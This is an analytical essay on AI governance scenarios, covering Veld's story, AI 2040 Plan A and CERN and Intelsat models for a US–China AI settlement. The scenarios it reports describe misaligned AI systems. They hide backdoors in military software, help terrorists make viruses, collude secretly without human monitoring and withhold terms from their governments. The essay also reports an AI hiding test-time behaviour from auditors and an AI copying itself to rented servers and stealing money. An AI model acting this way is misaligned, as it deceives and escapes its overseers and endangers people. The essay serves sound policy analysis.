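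Some of these governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and missiles, and it hides backdoors in the military software of others. It also helps terrorist groups make viruses. Deep-2, DeepCent's improved model, controls much of China's military technology. Neither AI can get into any country's nuclear command systems. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent and expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves, so they try to provoke a wider war.

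On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained the lead in AI, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 talks them out of it, because the AI systems behind the threats do not fear retaliation as a human government would. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but takes no further military action. Now that a wider war looks unlikely, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 directly, without human monitoring, and propose a settlement.

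| Party | Source of its power | What it can threaten | Share of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | Chinese military technology and the trust of China's leaders | War with conventional weapons | 50 per cent |
| Agent-4 | Governments that run it, hacked military software, terrorist groups | Drone and missile attacks, engineered viruses | 25 per cent |
| Elara-3, for the United States and its allies | The largest stock of AI computing power | Outgrowing both rivals, and probably winning a war | 25 per cent, and control of Earth |

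The three AI systems settle these shares among themselves. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and China is far stronger than any country that runs Agent-4. The three then propose a public treaty on AI arms control. To uphold both the treaty and the secret division of space, they design a new Consensus-1, the treaty-enforcing AI that Veld took from AI 2027.

Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, which accepts. Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their governments about the arms control treaty and leave out the rest. By the end of December, the United States, China and the few other countries with enough computing power to disrupt a pause have signed the treaty.

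### Why the weaker side gets three-quarters

Oddly, two AI systems with about a 10 per cent chance of winning a war get 75 per cent of space. Veld acknowledges that they ask for more than their strength justifies. He explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather have a guaranteed smaller share than risk losing everything.

A rough calculation shows how much this explanation has to carry. Let u(s) be the value to people of a share s of space, with u(0) = 0, and let W be the damage that a war would do on Earth. If the American side would win with probability 0.9 and then take everything, the settlement is better than war when

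u(0.25) > 0.9u(1) − W

If W were zero, accepting the deal would make sense only if a quarter of space were worth more than nine-tenths as much as all of it. That may be true, since a quarter of the universe is more than anyone knows how to use. W is also very large, because engineered viruses are ready for release, so accepting the deal is defensible.

Elara-3's failure to get better terms is harder to explain. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 cared only about their expected share of space, they would have preferred any offer above 10 per cent to fighting. But they know that Elara-3 hates the prospect of war more than they do, and they use this in bargaining. Elara-3's good values therefore leave the people it serves with less bargaining power, though they also make it report the terms honestly.

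### A year of switched-off data centres

The treaty takes effect before the technology to enforce it is ready. Enough of the chips that run only Consensus-1 will take nearly a year to make. Until then the signatories rely on cruder methods:

1. In January 2028 they switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. On the rest they cut the high-speed cables between chips, without which the chips can't train large models. Inspectors from several countries stay on site.
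2. They fit large data centres with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm that nobody is training AI there, and reconnect the cables.
3. In the spring the first of the new chips arrive and Consensus-1 starts work. By the end of the year it runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI development.

The shutdown throws the economy into disarray. People can still use AI services, with strict limits, only because those services had needed just 13 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The companies had used most of the rest internally.

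The first of the three stages depends least on new inventions, because an inspector can see that a building is dark or a cable is missing. Its weak point is undeclared compute. Intelligence agencies hope they have kept this below 5 per cent of the world total, but 5 per cent would be half as much hardware as is legally switched on, and the only hardware still wired for training. Coe and Vaynman found this difficulty with limits of zero.

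The United States also needs mass surveillance to make sure Agent-4 is not adding to its biological weapons. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are ready to attack if the treaty fails. Veld thinks a failed treaty followed by a world war is as plausible as a treaty that holds. He wrote the version in which the treaty holds largely because it was easier to model. He also notes that the early measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

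### What more parties change

A closer race makes every company more reluctant to slow down, but it also produces a wider variety of AI systems. Veld argues that this variety makes it more likely that at least one company will succeed at alignment. In this scenario, unlike in AI 2027, an aligned model from another company is only slightly behind Agent-4 and ready to replace it when it is shut down. Veld admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than most of the team.

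Having more parties also makes coalitions possible. A contributor to the online discussion *a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis* predicts that partly aligned AI systems will gather around human interests and that misaligned ones may then form a rival group. Something close to this happens in Veld's story, where members gain a lot from the coalition. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, a lone misaligned system facing a stronger aligned one gets the smaller part of space. In Veld's story, Deep-2 and Agent-4 are also the weaker side, but together they have a foothold in China and more than a dozen other countries, and they get most of space.

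The coalition probably makes the bargain easier to reach, because Elara-3 faces one joint proposal instead of two competing ones. But it also makes the bargain harder to enforce, because nobody can recall Agent-4's published weights, so inspectors have to worry about every large group of chips in the world.

People might have been able to split the coalition by making one of its members a better offer. In another online exchange, *Why do they collude with each other rather than with some human*, one participant doubts that humans would credibly offer AI systems large shares of all future resources. Another thinks humans might in some ways be better able than AI systems to make such an offer believable. In Veld's story, the White House agrees to give up three-quarters of space, but only after the AI systems have worked out the terms and acquired the weapons to insist on them.

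Elara-3 protects human interests, mainly those of its own side. It keeps Earth for people and avoids a war. Over the following decades it also helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that Deep-2 and Agent-4 have betrayed them. Countries join a world government led by the United States. Some governments had turned to Agent-4 because they feared American domination, but the treaty they signed led to it.

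### Would the parties really sign?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted the deal for two reasons. To bargain from strength, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove to Elara-3 that they had the weapons they claimed, which would spoil their efforts to hide the weapons. Other countries would also wonder why the United States was giving up its advantage.

Veld answered that secrecy matters only to an attacker who plans to wait. If the talks fail, Agent-4 and Deep-2 plan to strike at once, and Elara-3 could do little to disarm them in the time available. This answer seems good for the day of the talks but weaker for the following year, when Elara-3 knows about the weapons and the United States has strong reason to search for them.

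On the second point, he agreed that other governments would be suspicious. He thought they would sign anyway, because the alternatives were war or powerlessness and because every AI system would urge them to. He assumed that these systems are superhuman at persuasion. If they are, a government's signature would be very poor evidence that the treaty was in its interest.

Kokotajlo called the scenario's rush from upheaval to grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises his team runs, but he thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out.

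### Who governs once Consensus-1 is running

The most far-reaching criticism in the comments, signed "Ariadne", is that people would stop governing even if the treaty favoured them. An AI that follows people's instructions leaves them in charge and free to make mistakes. Ariadne argues that Consensus-1 instead serves people's interests whatever they ask for, which does not leave them in charge. As Consensus-1 came to manage more of the world, the American committee that oversees AI would have to approve its decisions without being able to check them. Its members would believe they were in control while holding a "Toy Steering Wheel". Eventually Consensus-1 would conclude that human leaders were the main threat to stability and would manage them too.

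Ariadne misreads parts of the story. It says that humans design the treaty and stay on Earth forever, but in the story AI systems design it and people settle their quarter of space. Ariadne also assumes that Consensus-1 exists to maximize global stability. In the story its task is to enforce particular terms, so the prediction that it would turn on its overseers needs further argument. But the claim that officials could approve decisions they cannot check seems right, and it applies before Consensus-1 exists. In December 2027 the White House already depends on Elara-3's account of talks that no human heard.

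Veld replied to several other readers, but no reply from him appears under this comment. His commentary on the scenario comes closest to answering it. He compares Consensus-1 to a government, which people who fear that their neighbours will steal from them accept because it is strong enough to enforce the law on everyone. The comparison leaves out how people get rid of a government they dislike, either by voting against it or because its soldiers and officials refuse to obey. Veld describes no way to amend the treaty or replace Consensus-1.

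He also told another reader that humans will probably lose power to a superintelligent AI unless it is extremely well aligned. Two of the three systems that design Consensus-1 are misaligned, so people are safe only if Elara-3 catches everything the other two try to hide in the design. Even the designers are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 will honour their division of space.

Veld tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He was surprised that his scenario ended up so close to AI 2027 and could not tell whether the similarity reflected something real or his own lack of imagination.

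## AI 2040: a slowdown negotiated and inspected by governments

In AI 2027 and in Veld's scenario, AI systems write the treaty and human officials sign it. The AI Futures Project followed AI 2027 with *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), in which officials draft a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team subtitled it "The least bad plan we currently know of" and calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. The team uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for writing out a policy in detail to see how it would work in practice, as Kevin Frazier explained when he interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare.

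In the scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and tries to thwart the Americans whenever it has reason to. Scott Alexander explains this unusual rule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, so his account is well informed but not independent.

### Why the two governments agree

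In the late 2020s, AI companies are close to automating their own research. After several alarms like the one over Anthropic's Mythos model, the US government concludes that it is losing control of events. Its analysts keep warning that if the US slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage, so the President proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), on whose podcast Kokotajlo gave an interview in late July, date this decision to 2028 or 2029.

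China accepts because it shares the American fears and because it is losing, and an enforced tie is better for it than second place. China had much the same motives in AI 2027, but the President turned it down, so the deal depends on a President who sees the American lead differently.

Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez two reasons why a President might agree to a slowdown. Nuclear weapons almost never go off by accident, but he thinks that under current conditions, advanced AI systems would more likely than not turn on the country that built them. Nuclear weapons are also of little use in domestic politics, whereas superintelligence could let a President end American democracy. If he is right, winning the race would be worth much less to most Americans than it appears, and the country would give up little by slowing down.

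The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will think it is losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists fields where China is ahead, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and drones. A confident, rising country may not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid ruin. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China did catch up, its motive for a deal would weaken but America's would grow, since whoever is falling behind has more reason to want one. That answer is reasonable when both countries agree on who is behind, but neither has that reason to want a deal if each expects to win.

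### Finding the chips

The two countries don't trust each other, so the deal has to be safe for each of them even if the other cheats as hard as it can. Alexander describes three steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few factories make them, in places such as Taiwan, the United States and China. The governments tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure that they do.
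2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, with the power use to match. Investigators trace the rest through the sales records of chip designers and manufacturers. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent.
3. They move all these chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors can enter. There the auditors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it.

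The equipment shows whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an existing one, partly by limiting and recording the traffic between groups of chips. Much of it does not exist yet, and Alexander says it would take one or two years to get ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, the first installations would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

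The cost is tiny compared with what companies spend on data centres, but the delay is more worrying. If a President decided in 2029 with nothing ready, equipping the whitesites would take until 2030 or 2031, and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Veld's signatories also lacked finished equipment, and had to switch off nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power while they waited. Kokotajlo wants hardware companies to start building the monitoring devices now, so that governments could reach a deal quickly if they wanted one.

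### What companies may still build

Plan A slows AI development but does not stop it. Today's American and Chinese companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training and selling models in the monitored data centres. A capability ceiling applies to all of them, and both countries raise it at the same time and by the same amount. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that the world was "on track for this really scary status quo". Under the plan, many companies in several countries would instead scale up slowly.

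| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028–29 | The President proposes the deal and China accepts |
| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable models under the shared ceiling |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85 per cent in a year |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at AI systems about as good as the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs |
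| About 2040 | Governments judge their AI systems fully aligned and give them limited powers, and superintelligence follows |

Most of the progress under the ceiling comes from adding chips. The plan holds back improvements in algorithms because inspectors can see a data centre, whereas an algorithm can spread to a secret project as soon as somebody learns of it. But a growing stock of chips makes it more dangerous if the deal breaks down. Tom Davidson, a critic whose argument appears in *Additional research for Plan A*, calls these chips "dry tinder", because companies could quickly turn them to AI research if the rules collapsed. Kokotajlo concedes that a renewed race might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the original one. Another version of the plan would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and the team considers it a serious competitor.

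Rapid growth could also start a new contest. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The countries therefore confine AI-driven industry to monitored economic zones and use tradable computing permits to limit growth to one doubling a year.

During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment. The plan does not assume that they can be trusted. Guards search people who enter or leave the data centres, and network connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AI systems from rival companies and countries watch one another and report anything suspicious to people. This last measure fails if the systems collude, as rival systems did in AI 2027 when they conspired against both governments.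 The other safeguards therefore matter more, but Alexander accepts that none of them would contain a true superintelligence.

*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes the objection that even expert-level systems are too dangerous: "A million digital von Neumanns is an apocalyptic event", a reference to John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century. It also includes a reply questioning how such a system would take over, given that monitors would require it to explain the whole technique behind any more powerful successor it designed. In AI 2027, Agent-4 hands its developers a design for such a successor and asks them to trust it.

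AI systems help settle affairs between countries only at the end of the scenario, around 2040. Once people are confident that the systems are aligned, governments let them control things like nuclear weapons. Elected or party leaders still set day-to-day policy, but an AI system would refuse an order to launch missiles for no reason. By then different countries may have given their AI systems different values, and Alexander expects the systems to bargain over any conflicts in ways that people can't follow. AI 2027 reaches this point in 2028 or 2029, with systems that nobody has had time to study.

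### Publishing the research

Companies have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters. Kokotajlo calls this "total research transparency". But the plan tries to keep some conversations between customers and AI systems private.

Publication is meant to let outsiders spot dangerous experiments and learn which values a company is putting into its models. It is also meant to let safety researchers build on one another's work, and to help smaller companies and other countries catch up so that no single firm controls all the most capable AI. *Total research transparency would be nice*, which treats Plan A as basically an arms control deal, summarizes the safety benefit in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

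*Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills on the job. The discovery could be very valuable, but regulators approve models by studying them before release, and those studies would be useless for a model that kept changing. Because the research is public, experts worldwide notice it. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

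The openness that reveals the discovery of continual learning also makes it available to any secret project. The scenario describes continual learning as "a huge gift" to such a project. A participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement therefore wants almost the opposite policy, in which only researchers with security clearance would learn of important advances, and Chinese and American officials would sit in each other's laboratories. Another participant asked what would keep that arrangement stable, since each government could secretly run a very efficient algorithm that both knew about but the public did not.

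Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to them if there is enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Another drawback of secrecy for a settlement is that it gives the most dangerous knowledge to the two parties best able to build a hidden data centre.

Customer privacy is a weaker part of the plan. Under zero data retention, an AI company keeps no record of what its customers ask. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the scenario guarantees this for computing power equal to at most 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. A partial guarantee covers up to 100 million. Computing with no such guarantee is capped at 100 billion, a million times the fully private allowance. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that in an economy that runs on AI, a government that can read this traffic can watch almost everything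 people do.

One of the authors answered that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, where fewer companies would control advanced AI and the public would know less about them. He also said the plan would still work if far more AI use were private and companies could release the weights of advanced models, which the plan bans. This concession suggests that the deal's inspectors need much less access than the scenario gives them. But another participant pointed out that a government could keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules. The rival government would have no obvious reason to object.

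### Data centres as hostages

Plan A's main defence against a violator is to make new computing power easy to destroy. China builds new data centres in Canada, within American reach, and the United States builds some in Mongolia, within China's. If one country breaks the deal, the other can destroy the violator's new data centres, though it must expect to lose its own. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo wants it to return both countries to roughly the computing power they had when they signed, so that neither can use what it built under the deal to win a renewed race.

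This deal resembles the standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy*, except that both countries agree to stay vulnerable and can check that they are. That partly solves Fearon's commitment problem, because a country that grows stronger under the deal can lose much of its new strength if it breaks its promises.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the arrangement could be unstable. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each country can hide enough weapons to survive an attack and strike back. Hostage data centres are exposed, so during a crisis or a false alarm a country may want to seize or destroy the other's before it loses its own. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. China could also come out ahead by destroying both countries'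 data centres if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's.

These objections seem stronger when the violation is small. If inspectors found a few thousand unregistered chips, destroying much of both economies in response would be absurd, and both governments would know that. The threat is more believable if one country openly leaves the deal and starts racing, since the other would then have little left to lose. Plan A therefore needs smaller penalties for smaller violations, but the critics find almost nothing in it about how the two governments would choose them.

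Ordinary rule-making has the same gap. In the scenario, countries ban a training method when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" thinks it unsafe. *Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures exist to keep the stronger party from simply getting its way. A government would want to know how it could win a dispute before putting valuable property within its rival's reach. A fair procedure may be hard to find, because China and America would each object to one that let the other countries outvote it.

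The authors had debated how much structure to include in the plan. One said they would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one, and that even public research, mutual vulnerability and case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present. In the interview, Kokotajlo compared the deal to the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact and settle problems as they came up, although each country would still spy on the other. The comparison makes cooperation between enemies easier to imagine, but that alliance had a common enemy and broke up soon after the enemy's defeat, while Plan A has to last more than a decade.

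Other countries join later, until the deal covers every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each regulates its own companies and can verify what the others are doing. In return for following the rules, the countries that join receive data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and considers their participation a nice gesture more than a necessity. Friedman objects that the scenario calls worldwide participation "surprisingly easy" and treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places instead of countries with their own interests. Each would be accepting data centres that a superpower had promised to destroy in a crisis.

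### A covert project's chances

The authors expect China to consider cheating, and one branch of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project. Their estimate of its chances runs roughly as follows:

1. China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. Both countries are competent: China hides the chips well and America carries out the inspections properly.
2. China could probably hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving America unambiguous evidence. The authors give this range an 80 per cent chance of containing the true figure. Their median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before they allow for later detection.
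3. The branch gives the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The whole world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research. The project has therefore only about one two-hundredth of the computing power of the open research.
4. Computing power largely determines how fast AI improves, so the project falls behind. It can copy published algorithms but not the new chips in the whitesites.
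5. To win, it has to avoid detection for long enough and also improve fast enough. The authors put the chance of both at under 10 per cent in this scenario and conclude that cheating would not be worth it.

Alexander reports that a project with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. That is barely longer than the time between the deal and 2040. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but a surviving covert project would make a long pause riskier. The authors say that by 2040 better verification, including reliable lie detectors, would make them very confident that no such project existed. The later years of the deal therefore depend on inspection methods that are further from being developed than those used at the start.

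The estimate also assumes that nobody finds a drastically better algorithm. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant calculated that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform between 1.5 and 6 million petaFLOP (million billion arithmetic operations) per second. He assumed that one petaFLOP per second is enough to run a human brain, so the hidden chips could run more than a million minds if someone knew how to program them. An author replied that this was why the plan limits algorithms so heavily. Alexander accepts that such an agreement becomes impossible once university-sized computers can train dangerous AI.

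A low chance of winning doesn't by itself make cheating a bad bet. Let q be the chance that the project wins, and p the chance that America catches it first. Otherwise the project neither wins nor comes to light, and China keeps the benefits of the deal. With V, G and L again standing for the value of complying, the gain from winning and the loss if caught, China gains by cheating when

qG − pL + (1 − p − q)V > V

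which simplifies to

q(G − V) > p(L + V)

When q is 0.1, V is 10 and L is 30, and America catches every project that does not win (p = 0.9), cheating is worthwhile only if the prize, G, is above 370. The threshold falls to 210 if America catches half of all projects, and to 90 if it catches a fifth. The conclusion that cheating is not worthwhile therefore depends on a good chance of detection as well as a poor chance of victory, or else on a prize that isn't enormous.

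On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader objected that China might sign and cheat just to slow America down, and would benefit even if its covert project failed. The reader concluded that such a project was much more likely than 10 per cent. The 10 per cent in AI 2040 is the chance that a covert project succeeds, which is consistent with China being quite likely to try one. China would also slow America down by signing and complying. That benefit is part of V in the formula, and China risks losing it by cheating. If America catches half of all covert projects, raising V from 10 to 50 raises the gain needed to justify cheating from 210 to 450.

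The objection is stronger if America would overlook a small violation to save the deal. China could then run a secret project at little risk, even if the project was unlikely to succeed. Another reader of the blog described Plan A as America using some of its lead for several years of alignment research, "knowing China will cheat at the margins and eventually leave". AI 2040 is more hopeful about how long the deal will last, but it plans for hidden chips and for a breakdown.

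The estimate also depends on when the deal begins. In the scenario, it begins about a year before AI systems can take over the coding in AI research. One author writes that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began well into the intelligence explosion. Starting earlier than in the scenario would be safer. The team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remains quite uncertain about the result.

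### What an audit can miss

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a further objection, citing research that Anthropic published in July 2026. By the reader's account, less than a tenth of a model's internal activity is in a form that the model can report and auditors can readily inspect. The reader added that researchers could alter this part, and that when they removed the model's internal signs that it was being tested, it showed behaviour it had concealed. A cheat might therefore pass an audit by hiding its intentions in the activity that auditors can't readily inspect.

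This objection matters less than it seems for most of Plan A's inspections. Auditors at a whitesite record what the chips send to one another, and they can verify that a data centre is not training a new model even if they don't know the existing model's goals. The plan also assumes that expert-level AI systems may be misaligned and aims to contain them. The objection is much more serious around 2040, when governments have to decide whether their AI systems are trustworthy enough to control nuclear weapons. If most of a model's thinking is still hidden then, the pause would have to continue.

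Inspectors also depend on reports when they first count the chips. Nvidia's sales records can help them trace chips that reached China, but they would need Chinese records for chips made in Chinese factories before they arrived. A government planning to cheat would start by falsifying those records. AI 2040's range for hidden chips allows for a year of such preparation, and longer preparation would presumably leave more chips unaccounted for.

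### Would an American government do this?

Critics attacked the plan from opposite directions. Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told the outlet, and the scenario supports him, since its economy almost doubles in a year. Alexander argues that the economy would grow faster under Plan A's slowdown than most accelerationists expect it to grow without one.

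*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter halt to development. Plan A includes a long pause, called Plan S, as an alternative, and Kokotajlo says it "might even be better than Plan A". Alexander's main argument against a very long pause is that agreements break down. He cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely lasted two years.

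The most obvious doubt is whether any American government would behave as the scenario requires. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and would need to accept most of the AI safety community's views before they saw a reason to link them. The reader thought that politicians who accepted those views might nationalise the AI companies instead. The government already has legal powers it could use, and voters who dislike the companies would probably approve. Plan A needs politicians to be alarmed enough to adopt it, but it also depends on private companies continuing to compete, which nationalisation could end.

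One of the plan's authors wrote in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that the plan depends on the American government changing course, and so "probably won't happen regardless of the timeline". He expects political support to grow as AI affects more people, but by then it might be too late. In the interview, Kokotajlo changed the order of events. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. If that is true, the first step would not require a treaty, but an American government would have to accept his argument before taking a step its analysts have always warned against.

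*AI 2040* puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at between 5 and 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the plan is adopted and avoids catastrophe. He argues that every alternative he knows is worse, including a Plan B that relies on sabotaging China, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*. In a postscript quoted by *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, *AI 2040* asks critics to compare the plan with real alternatives rather than a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices. Alexander similarly calls the plan a floor, and says anyone with another policy for AI should be able to say where it leads and why that would be better.

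## Joint projects and offers to share the benefits

Under Plan A, American and Chinese companies keep building separate AI systems while inspectors watch. The two countries could instead merge their projects, or the leading country could offer the other a share of the benefits if it stops.

The merger that AI 2027's diplomats consider has two names borrowed from real organisations, "CERN for AI" and "Intelsat for AGI", but the scenario gives no terms for either. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. A merger would put each government's engineers inside the project it most fears, but each government would still want inspections to check that the other had no second project at home.

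### A laboratory that publishes its results

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Each member has one vote on CERN's council, however much it pays. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. So CERN had no secrets to keep from the Soviet Union, and it worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and what its physicists had learned in the meantime didn't matter.

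Little of this carries over to AI. If a shared laboratory published its model's weights, any state or criminal group with enough chips could run the model. If it kept them secret, somebody would have to hold them. If each member had one vote, a project with two members would deadlock whenever they disagreed, and in a larger project the other members could outvote both superpowers. France and Switzerland would gain little by seizing a particle collider, but a country that hosted the world's most capable AI could gain a great deal by seizing the data centre. A member that left would take its researchers' knowledge of the algorithms with it, and only a shortage of chips would keep it from continuing the work alone.

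A scenario in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "CERN for AI" for something quite different, a European Union body that runs safety research on 35 per cent of the computing power in the EU's new public data centres. This is closer to the real CERN, because rivals risk less by publishing safety techniques than by publishing model weights, but it involves much less than a merger.

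### An enterprise with weighted votes

In 1964 the United States set up Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to own and run a global system of communications satellites, although the United States had the technology and money to act alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and the goodwill of developing countries. It also needed other governments' consent, because the system required ground stations on their territory.

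An American company, COMSAT, managed the system, and the United States had a majority of the votes. But fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 per cent, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

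Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement to AI. The proposal is explicitly a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

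| | CERN | Intelsat under its first agreements | Intelsat for AGI (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per member | By use of the system; US 60.1 per cent at first, never below 50.5 | By equity; US 52 per cent |
| Who has the technology | Anyone, through publication | Members, with free access to inventions and technical data | Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights |
| Where the equipment is | Switzerland and France | Satellites in orbit, ground stations in members' territory | Founders' territory, half of it in the US |
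| What holds back a member that leaves | Nothing | Very little; regional systems later competed with Intelsat | Secrecy, encryption and loss of AI-related trade |

China is not a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. It could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that more likely. But China would have very little say. The United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to train into the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders hold 15 per cent of the equity, which brings the founders' total to 67 per cent, just over two-thirds. Even if China bought the full 23 per cent available to later members, the founders could still outvote it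 on every decision.

Forethought proposes two safeguards that would let US allies restrain Washington if it tried to take over the project once AGI exists. Every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and the weights could be decrypted only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. The encryption is conditional on technical feasibility, which is a large condition because a model has to be in usable form wherever it runs, including in the half of the data centres on American soil. The United States would also have plenty of time there to look for a way round the kill switches.

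Intelsat did eventually restrain the United States. The allies had accepted the first agreements in return for a promise to renegotiate, and Washington kept it. From 1973 the new terms capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took the management away from COMSAT. The draft treaty for AGI is also interim, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But the United States still needed its partners' ground stations in 1973. A country that controls most of an AGI project may need its partners much less five years after the project succeeds, so the second negotiation could easily fail to restrain it.

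The larger problem with Intelsat as a model for a US–China settlement is that it was never a settlement between rivals. Its permanent agreements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, so it could not have kept the Soviet Union out. The Soviet Union instead set up a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, which stayed small. According to Forethought, Intelsat succeeded largely as a way for the United States and its allies to outdo a rival. Forethought's 2026 proposal would do the same for AI, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought acknowledges that its project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and could therefore lead to racing or conflict. For the project to become a settlement, China would need its own part of the weights, its own switch, some of the data centres and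 more than a third of the votes.

### Settlements in think-tank and government scenarios

Özcan and colleagues wrote five scenarios, each with two endings, for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The United States and China reach a settlement in two of the scenarios, but not by building AI together.

In "Diplomacy", the alarm comes from Nova, a commercial AI system. In late 2027 a user tells it to make fast profits, and it copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before anyone shuts it down. In February 2029 another American company announces that it can't safely release its newest model, and asks both governments to ban models above a certain capability. The US and Chinese leaders talk on a hotline set up after the Nova incident. Both refuse to stop development at home, partly because they couldn't rule out a secret project abroad. Instead they agree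 to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, to tighten data centre security, and to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations).

This is a modest deal, but each government can check the main part of it by watching what the other's companies sell. It does not cover military AI. In one ending it also keeps the newest models from outside safety researchers, who have to test their ideas on older ones. In July 2031 a new President lets one company run research agents in classified government data centres for a year. Beijing does the same within days, and the race resumes.

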